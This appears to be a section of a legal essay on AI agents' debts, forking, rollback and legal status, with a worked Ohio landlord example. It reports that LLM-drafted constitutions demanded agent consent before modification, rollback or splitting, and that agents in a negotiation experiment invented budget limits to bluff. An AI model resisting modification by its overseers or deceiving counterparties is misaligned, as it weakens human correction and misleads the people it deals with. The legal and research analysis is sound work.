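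The Chicago company might argue that there is no transfer to undo, because section 10.008 of the Texas code passes property to the new companies without "any transfer or assignment having occurred". But Texas law also preserves creditors' existing rights. In January 2022 the Federal Circuit, another federal appeals court, relied on this in ruling against Plastronics, a company that had tried to use a division to escape royalties it owed to an inventor named Hwang. Pillsbury's *Plastronics LTL and the Texas Two Step* notes that this was the first decision of its kind by a federal appeals court, though it is not binding precedent. The judges also reasoned from contract law that a debtor cannot hand over its duties in a way that materially reduces the other side's chance of payment, according to Mondaq's *Plastronics LTL and the Texas Twostep*. Delaware's statute on dividing companies leaves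 less room for the Chicago company's argument, because it makes every resulting company liable if the plan is a fraudulent transfer.

This law also helps explain Johnson & Johnson's difficulty. Without the funding agreement, LTL would have had little but its debts, and the claimants could have attacked the division as a fraudulent transfer. But the agreement left LTL too well funded to qualify for Chapter 11.

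A further safeguard applies when a business moves its assets to a new company and closes the old one. A company that buys another's assets does not normally take on the seller's debts, but American courts make an exception if the buyer is a "mere continuation" of the seller. They look for shared owners and managers, a price that was too low, and a seller that no longer exists. If the Antwerp company closed and the Chicago company continued under the same owner, a court might well apply the exception. The test does not suit a split in which both companies keep trading.

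It would suit forked agents even less. Every copy starts with the same weights and memory as the original, so every copy would look like a continuation of it. If agents owed their own debts, a copy that existed for ten minutes to test an internet connection would owe $900,000. Basing liability on who received the assets, as fraudulent-transfer law and the European cap both do, makes more sense for such a copy.

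### What a fork would need

Because the law creates companies, a state can refuse to recognise a division that has no plan. No government controls whether somebody copies a file, so agents would split without registering the division. The law would need a default for these cases, and it could adapt the Texas rule for debts missing from the plan. Every copy with the original's memory would then owe everything the original owed until someone registered a division, which would give an agent a strong reason to register.

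The register would have to record when the split happened, which copies resulted, and what each received. Delaware has a useful precedent. Shearman & Sterling's *A Comparison of Divisive Merger Statutes in Delaware and Texas* (2018) explains that a company that divides there must name a "division contact" in its plan. For six years, a creditor can write to the contact to find out which company now owes the debt. For agents, the contact should be a person or company outside the fork. It should also hold the log up to the moment of the split, because each copy might delete its own.

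Any plan for dividing an agent's assets could fail if the copies share keys. Suppose two copies are each assigned $500,000, but both still hold the private key to the one account that contains the money. Whichever copy spends first can take the whole million. A valid split should therefore require new accounts with new keys and cancellation of the old key. Until then, both copies should be liable for every payment or contract signed with the old key. People who owed money to the original also need protection, because both copies might demand payment. Paying the copy named in the register should discharge the debt.

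Shared memory also raises the question of what each copy knows. A complaint that reached the original before the split is in both copies' records, so it should count as notice to both. A later complaint to one copy should count as notice to the other if they still use the same memory files. If they don't, it should count only if it meets the Uniform Commercial Code's test for notice within an organisation.

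Memory also makes the European cap less suitable for agents than for companies. The cap counts assets with a price, such as cash and stock. An agent's most valuable possession might be its record of customers, prices and past mistakes, and a copy would take all of that with it even if it received no money. An indebted agent could stop while a debt-free copy went on earning from the same customers. If agents owed their own debts, a copy that carried on the original's business with its memory should owe them without a cap. Human debtors cannot escape their debts by moving their skills elsewhere either, but bankruptcy eventually lets them keep what they earn. The copy would need similar relief. An instance that shares only the weights should owe nothing, since otherwise every user of a popular model would be exposed to strangers' debts.

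### Merging two agents, or restoring an old one

Mergers are easier, because the company that survives takes on the debts of both. A merger can still hurt creditors. Suppose one company has $300,000 and owes $100,000, and another has $100,000 and owes $500,000. Together they have $400,000 and owe $600,000, so each creditor gets about 67% of what they are owed. Without the merger, the first company's creditors would have got 100%, and the second's would have got only 20%. EU law lets creditors demand safeguards, such as a guarantee, if the companies' finances make this necessary.

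If two agents combined only their memory files, their debts could stay separate. The law should merge the debts only when the agents' accounts merge, because a creditor can check an account but not the contents of a memory.

A company can dismiss its directors, but company law has no equivalent of rolling an agent back to an earlier version. Suppose an agent borrows $20,000 on 1 June and its owner then restores the version of 31 May. The restored agent has no record of the loan, but the lender has paid out the money. The debt must survive, just as a person who loses their memory still has to repay the bank. Otherwise any agent could cancel its debts by restoring a backup.

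A rollback can also harm the agent's own side, since an agent that paid an invoice on 3 June and was then restored to its 31 May state might pay it again. Debts and payments should therefore be recorded where a rollback can't change them, for example with the bank or in the register of A-corps that Arbel and colleagues propose.

### Rules drafted by AI agents

Language models have recently drafted rules on some of these events. For *Can AI agents make law?*, Ricaud and Galushko (2026) had them write a constitution for an imaginary community of AI agents. In each session, one model played all the characters: an idealist, a pragmatist, a libertarian, a communitarian, an expert on digital rights and a neutral secretary. Half of the sessions added an authoritarian called the Hegemon. In half of the sessions, the imaginary world was open to humans.

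The debaters first proposed articles separately, then responded to an anonymous list of all the proposals and made their final arguments. The secretary drafted the constitution, and the debaters voted on every clause. Six model families took part in April 2026, including versions of Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek. Their forty sessions produced 627 clauses, which Ricaud and Galushko compared with 187 national constitutions and with laws on digital rights.

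Rules requiring an agent's consent before anyone modifies it appeared in 35 of the 40 sessions and in all six families. Most resemble the rules on medical treatment or personal data, and Mistral's constitutions repeated the EU's definition of consent to data processing almost word for word. The new element is that some clauses require the agent's consent before anyone rolls it back, merges it with another identity or splits it from one.

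Thirteen clauses, from eleven sessions, deal with rollback. Several give an agent the right to return to an earlier state, and one forbids others from forcing it back except as a last resort. Ricaud and Galushko point out that human law has no right to become a previous version of oneself, and consider this the closest the models came to a new legal idea. But consent assumes that whoever agrees will still be there afterwards, and no clause addresses whether an agreement made before a rollback or a fork binds the agent that exists after it.

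The 35 out of 40 figure is weak evidence that AI agents care about consent. The instructions asked for rights, duties and prohibitions, which encourages such clauses. The digital-rights expert, who spoke first in every session and could look up European documents on the subject, was the source of 36% of the clauses that could be traced. The design may also partly explain the missing question, because the secretary had to compress each debate into two to four articles, which left little room for detail. Ricaud and Galushko suggest that a debate on a single topic might go deeper.

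None of the clauses they quote deals with debts, but the law on dividing companies suggests an answer to the question the models missed. A creditor's claim should survive a split because the creditor had no say in it. The same reasoning applies to any consent that somebody else has paid for. Suppose an agent borrows $20,000 and agrees that the lender may read its log until it repays the loan. If the agent forks a month later, both copies should be bound, because otherwise the agent could withdraw its consent by forking. But if an agent has agreed to be reset and nobody has relied on that agreement, each copy could decide again for itself, just as a patient who has agreed to an operation can still refuse it on the day.

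## What legal status an AI agent should have: four answers tested on one example

A rule for dividing an agent's debts is useful only if an agent can owe debts. At present none can, and whether any should depends on what legal status an agent ought to have. There are four main answers. The agent could have no status, so that the law treats everything it does as the act of a person or company. It could run inside a company that owns the money and is liable for the mistakes. A trustee could hold property for it. Or the law could recognise the agent itself as a person, as it recognises a newborn child.

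### No status, and a human behind every act

Gervais and Nay argue in *The Phantom Agent* that an agent needs no legal status, because courts can deal with purposeful software without deciding whether it has a mind. Courts rarely look into human minds either. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia farmer signed an agreement to sell his farm and later said he had been joking, but the court enforced the sale because his words and conduct had looked serious. American courts also convict companies of crimes by treating employees' knowledge as the company's own. On this view, courts use intent to decide who bears the consequences of an act, and they can apply it to software as long as the consequences fall on whoever deployed it.

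Gervais and Nay answer the objection that finding intent in an agent effectively makes it a legal person. They argue that such a finding applies to only one legal question at a time. In a claim for compensation, a judge could treat a chatbot's manipulation of a user as deliberate, but the chatbot would still be unable to commit a crime, own property or sign a lease. The defendant would also still be a human being or a company. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court treated the choices of TikTok's video-recommending algorithm as the company's own expression, and the company was the defendant.

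Gervais and Nay ran two experiments to show that the question is practical. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while the test environment kept breaking things, for instance by removing software the agent needed. In fifty trials the agent sometimes gave up, but it never swapped the task for an easier one. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated a software licence a hundred times and invented budget limits and costs that nobody had given them. A simulated negotiation cannot show how often a deployed agent would bluff, but an owner who lets an agent haggle can no longer plausibly call a bluff unforeseeable. This supports the old rule that whoever delegates a decision bears the risk of the outcome.

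They liken the result to the law on animals, which also pursue goals but whose owners pay for the damage they cause. They consider an AI system an even easier case because its behaviour can be traced to the design choices of identifiable people. This holds for most commercial agents, but less so for an agent whose owner has died or one that a stranger runs on downloaded weights. For harm that nobody can trace, they suggest compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund.

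English lawyers have reached a similar position. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts that the Ministry of Justice supports, published a statement on harm that AI causes by accident (Lavy, Munden and colleagues, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*). AI has no legal personality, so it cannot be liable, and the loss has to fall on the people and companies around it. The Taskforce concluded that existing law can mostly manage this without a special regime for AI, according to *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026), a report from SCL, a society of technology lawyers. The statement does not bind judges (Stevens & Bolton, *UKJT Legal Statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026).

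The two accounts differ on vicarious liability, which makes an employer pay for an employee's wrong even if the employer was careful. Gervais and Nay rely partly on this rule. The Taskforce thinks that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system as such, because an employer answers for a wrong that somebody else committed, and software that owes no duties cannot commit one. An English claimant therefore has to find a duty that the owner, user or developer personally broke. The more a system does without human input, the more likely it is that the developer will be the one who broke a duty, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. A careful owner could have to pay for an agent's mistake under the American approach but might owe nothing in England.

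### A company or a trust around the agent

Bayern's company without members and Arbel and colleagues' A-corp are both versions of the second answer, in which the agent itself remains a thing.

No comparable scheme exists for a trust, although the purpose trust that Simmons designed for a frozen body could be adapted to hold the agent's files and money and pay for its computing power. Unlike a company, a trust is not a separate legal person. The trustee owns the property, signs the contracts and appears in court, so a human being or a company is always in charge. Under American trust law, a trustee may delegate work but has to supervise whoever does it. An agent could therefore handle a trust's daily business, but the trustee could not walk away as the founder does in Bayern's scheme.

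Neither arrangement requires anyone to decide what the agent is. That is their main practical advantage, and also why some writers think they will eventually be inadequate.

### Why personhood now would make the law less coherent

Alexander and colleagues judge each status by how coherent it would leave the law, meaning whether the rules would still make sense together. They chose this test because legal philosophers who disagree about much else, such as Ronald Dworkin and H. L. A. Hart, accept it. The test also lets them avoid the question of whether AI systems feel anything.

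Alexander and colleagues admit that treating today's systems as things produces some odd results. When a mother sued Character.AI over a chatbot that her son had used before his death, the company argued that users have a constitutional right to receive the chatbot's speech, although in law a chatbot cannot speak. A 2024 Colorado statute defined high-risk AI systems as those that make important decisions or contribute substantially to them, even though the law attributes every such decision to a person. They think lawmakers can manage these strains with stricter liability, compulsory insurance and clearer copyright rules.

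Personhood would do more damage. A legal person has to be identifiable, and nobody can yet say which instance of a model is the person, whether it survives retraining, or who owes the debts when two systems merge. Punishment also needs a target, and ChatGPT is a mathematical model that may run on a different server each time. Creating a company for each system would add little, because AI developers are already companies and can set up subsidiaries.

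Making AI agents legal persons could also be unfair. One developer could create hundreds of AI persons, each collecting copyrights faster than any human author, while the victims of their mistakes sued defendants with no money. This is the weaker part of the argument because, as Alexander and colleagues acknowledge, a legislature could require every AI person to carry insurance. There is no similarly ready solution to the problem of deciding which instance is the person.

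### Why a company may not be enough later

Their view changes when they consider future systems that resemble people much more closely. Somebody will want to leave money to a companion robot, marry it, or set it free. A thing cannot inherit or consent, and partial reforms cause trouble elsewhere in the law. If a country let people marry robots but kept robots as property, a robot spouse could not legally sign an adopted child up for a school activity, and other countries would refuse to recognise the marriage.

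Alexander and colleagues compare this with slavery. Roman slaves ran businesses for their masters but could not be sued under early law, which became a serious inconvenience as trade grew. In the United States, the same person could be property under one state's law and free under another's. The Supreme Court tried to settle this conflict in *Dred Scott* but made it worse.

The history does show that the law works badly when it treats someone as half person and half thing. But the enslaved were people all along, and the law was wrong about them. Slavery is therefore a guide to the treatment of AI systems only if they are like people in the ways that matter, and the coherence test was supposed to avoid that question. A country that refused every robot marriage and every robot inheritance would have consistent rules. Alexander and colleagues answer that such a ban might not survive if enough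 people wanted these relationships. Much of their case depends on this prediction about public opinion.

Incorporating an AI system as a company would solve part of the problem, because nobody has to work out what the system really is first. The founding documents can specify which software, machines and outputs the company has rights and duties over, and lawmakers can grant it as many or as few rights as they find useful. A company could also make promises to an AI system easier to keep. When the researchers Greenblatt and Fish rewarded Anthropic's Claude for its cooperation in a pilot project, Claude had no account of its own that they could pay into, and they donated to charities it had chosen.

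However, the company would not be the AI system. Alexander and colleagues illustrate this with a grandfather who runs an art supply business. A court can dissolve the business but not the grandfather. He can control his company because he was a person before he founded it. An AI system would remain a thing, with no right to control the company that carried its name. The company avoids the identity puzzle because it is separate from the system, but for the same reason it cannot give the system any rights.

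Alexander and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that a company's rights can be revoked, and a right not to be enslaved gives little protection if a court can take it away. The second is that companies lack some rights for good reason. If they could vote, the people who run them would vote twice. The idea has also been poorly received. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, and the following year 285 politicians, researchers and other experts protested in an open letter.

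### Legal identity for some future systems

Alexander and colleagues therefore tentatively favour giving some future systems the legal identity that humans have. Such a system would hold rights that no government could cancel for convenience, including rights to due process, freedom from slavery and some form of continued existence. An "existence certificate" could replace the birth certificate. Today's chatbots and many later systems would not qualify and would legally remain things.

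They do not say which systems should qualify. They think that most philosophers would accept any being that is both sentient and able to act on moral reasons, and that lawmakers can work with imperfect definitions. The states that wrote the 1951 Refugee Convention disagreed deeply about what a refugee was, yet officials have applied their definition for 75 years.

Giving an AI system legal identity need not prevent safety measures. Unlike a human being, an AI system can be switched off and restarted, so a pause might not violate its right to exist. A developer could then recall a dangerous model without destroying it. Alexander and colleagues also suspect that a system confident of its rights would be more willing to cooperate with a recall, which is plausible but untested.

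Their argument is least complete on copying. They ask which instance of today's models would be the person, and treat the lack of an answer as a reason against personhood. For future systems, they limit legal identity to those that are "suitably individuated", so a system qualifies only if that question already has an answer. A robot with one body and no backup would qualify. But if somebody copied its files a year after it received its certificate, two systems would have a claim to the same certificate. Refugee officers don't face this problem, because a human applicant can't be copied after the interview.

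### Laws that refuse personhood

Several American states have ruled out AI personhood in advance. Idaho was the first, with the Idaho Legislature's *Prohibition of AI Personhood* (2022), which bars anyone from granting personhood to "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects". North Dakota followed in 2023 and Utah in 2024. In April 2026 Tennessee's Senate voted 26 to 6, and its House 93 to 2, to exclude AI from the legal definitions of "human being" and "natural person", according to AI Law Wiki's *State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The governor signed the bill. Legislators in twelve states have introduced such bills since 2022, according to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?*, an Effective Altruism Forum post summarising a longer report.

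These laws stop courts and agencies in those states from treating an AI system as a person. They do not affect companies run by software, contracts that software makes or trusts that pay for its upkeep. Idaho's statute expressly protects the companies and other entities that state law recognised before July 2022. An ordinary company formed since then should not need that protection, because it is still a company, but a new kind of legal person such as an A-corp might need it and would not have it.

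Ohio's pending bill, the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469*, goes much further. It would void any appointment of an AI system as an officer, director or manager of a company, and any marriage to an AI system. An AI system could not own or control property. The owner or user who employed it would be responsible for any harm it caused, and the developer could be liable for defects. If a company was deliberately underfunded to avoid paying for such harm, claimants could hold the people behind it liable. Calling a system "aligned" would not by itself reduce anybody's liability. According to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469*, the bill had two hearings in late 2025 and was still in a House committee in the spring of 2026. It will lapse if it does not pass before the session ends at the end of the year.

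Supporters mostly want to keep people responsible. The Ohio sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, says the law must draw a clear line between person and program as AI systems come to act more like people, according to Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems*. The sponsor of a similar Oklahoma bill wants to prevent companies from blaming accidents on their software, and compared AI to a hammer in an interview quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*. That bill passed the state's House 94 to 2. Some supporters also have religious reasons. When asked how he could be sure that AI would never have inner experience, Claggett answered that humans bear God's image.

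The worry about blame is reasonable, but a ban on personhood does little about it. A company can tell a jury that its software acted unpredictably whether or not the software is legally a person. California's AB 316 deals with that defence directly, without needing to mention personhood. Ohio's liability provisions would also help claimants, and they would work just as well without the sections on consciousness and marriage.

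Tony Rost, who runs an organisation called The Harder Problem, argues against these laws in *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (The Regulatory Review, 2026). None of them has an expiry date or requires a review, although the science is unsettled. In a survey, 582 AI researchers gave a median chance of 25 to 30% that some AI system would have inner experience within a decade. Rost would let the bans stand for ten years and then require legislators to vote again. He also thinks many of the bills had little to do with AI. Washington State's bill appeared three months after voters in the city of Everett gave legal rights to a river, and it lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects.

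Rost exaggerates when he writes that these laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal its own statutes. His better point is that institutions may avoid more than a law forbids. In 1996 Congress barred the federal public health agency from using its funds to promote gun control. It did not ban research on gun violence, yet funding for that research fell by 96%. A court or agency might likewise stop asking questions about AI that these laws left open.

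The two kinds of provision are also worth judging separately, because legislators can decide who holds rights, but their vote cannot change whether a machine can be conscious, which is a matter of fact. A ban on AI personhood currently confirms what courts would decide anyway. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animals, has challenged Utah's law in court on a different ground, arguing that the legislature intruded on the judges' role. The case was pending in June 2026.

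### Six flats in Columbus

Suppose a landlord owns a $900,000 building of six flats in Columbus, Ohio. From 2027 an AI agent advertises the flats, collects the rent and calls plumbers. The landlord dies on 1 March 2028, leaving a daughter in Lisbon. The agent carries on until 1 January 2029, when whoever is then in charge of the building pauses it and hires a local firm. On 1 May 2041 they restart the agent as two copies, one for lettings and one for repairs.

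In May 2041 a tenant writes three times about a smell from the boiler and her headaches. The copy of the agent that handles repairs files the messages as routine. On 1 June carbon monoxide from the boiler injures her, and her medical bills and lost earnings come to $1.2 million. In this example there is no insurance, and only the agent has been careless. Ohio gives injured people two years to sue.

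The building has a different owner in each version of the example. In the first, the agent has no legal status and the daughter inherited the flats. In the second, the landlord had put the building into a company, and the daughter inherited the company. In the third, the will left the building to a Columbus trust company, to house tenants and keep the agent running. In the fourth, the agent has legal identity and inherited the building, and the two copies have since taken three flats each.

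| Status of the agent | Whom the tenant can sue | Where | Until | From which assets | What she recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | The daughter | Ohio, with the papers delivered in Lisbon | 1 June 2043 | The building and the daughter's own $500,000 | $1,200,000 |
| Inside a company | The company | Ohio, through its registered agent | 1 June 2043 | The building | $900,000 |
| Served by a trust | The trust company, as trustee | Ohio, at its office | 1 June 2043 | The building | $900,000 |
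| Legal identity | The repairs copy, and perhaps the lettings copy | Ohio, but neither copy has an address | 1 June 2043, unless a pause stops the clock | Three flats, or all six | $450,000 or $900,000 |

The tenant does best when the agent has no legal status. Ohio landlords must keep the heating safe and are excused only if they neither knew nor should have known of the fault. The daughter gave her tenants an address for complaints and let software read them, so three messages to that address would almost certainly rule out that excuse. The claim rests on her own duty as a landlord, so it would succeed even if the Taskforce is right that nobody is vicariously liable for an AI system.

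The company and the trust protect the people behind them only while those people are careful. Restarting software after twelve years without testing it is probably careless, so if the daughter did that, the tenant could sue her personally as well as the company. Under American trust law, a trustee's own money is at risk if the trustee was personally at fault, for instance by never checking what the agent did with complaints. In both cases the tenant might recover everything. Gaps like the $300,000 one in the table existed before AI agents, since landlords have long put buildings into companies to limit their losses.

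Suppose nobody can find the owner because the landlord left no will and had no known relatives. Her property would go to the State of Ohio, but until an official learned of the building, the agent might go on collecting rent with no human principal. Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the tenant would have nobody to sue until somebody worked out who inherited. A company would still have a registered agent to accept the court papers, provided somebody had kept paying the fee. Whatever the AI agent's legal status, the building also needs somebody to maintain it and pay its yearly tax in the meantime, and the county can eventually seize it if the tax goes unpaid.

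Under the last answer, as with the collector in Ghent, the tenant can reach everything only if the law makes each copy liable for the other. No such rule exists. Delivering the papers would be awkward, and a judge might have to allow service by message, as Judge Orrick did with Ooki DAO. If the repairs copy then went into storage, a court would have to decide whether it was hiding. Ohio can pause the time limit on a claim when the defendant hides, but that rule was written for people.

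An older, smaller claim shows why the pause matters. Suppose a tenant moved out on 1 December 2028 and never got back a $1,500 deposit. The refund was due by the end of that month, and Ohio allows six years for claims on a written lease, so the right to sue expired at the end of 2034. If the daughter, the company or the trustee owned the building, the tenant had somebody to sue throughout those six years. If the agent owned it, the only defendant was in storage. A judge in 2041 would have to either reject a claim that nobody could have brought or revive one that was more than twelve years old. A representative with a duty to accept claims during a pause, as in the German rule, would avoid both outcomes.

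Legal identity would also raise questions about the pause. Alexander and colleagues think that switching a system off need not violate its right to exist. But this agent owned a building, and whoever paused it controlled the rent for twelve years. If the agent had a right to due process, it would presumably be entitled to a hearing before anyone paused it, and to another before anyone restarted it as two agents.

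Alexander and colleagues' reasons for legal identity would not cover this agent in any case. Nobody wants to marry it or free it, and it is hardly a distinct individual, since somebody can restart it as two copies. The practical choice for software that lets flats is between no legal status and working inside a company or trust. The tenant most needs a living person or a solvent company with a known address in Ohio.

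If Ohio passed House Bill 469, the daughter's liability would be even clearer, because the bill makes the owner or user responsible for harm that an AI system causes. A company could still own the building, but it could not appoint the agent as its manager. The bill's wording would cause a problem for the trust, because all assets associated with an AI system would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation". The developer, the trust company and the daughter could each claim to fit that description, and a literal reading might give the building to a software firm with no other connection to it. A judge would surely avoid that result, but the legislature could prevent the dispute by limiting the clause to assets that have no other owner.
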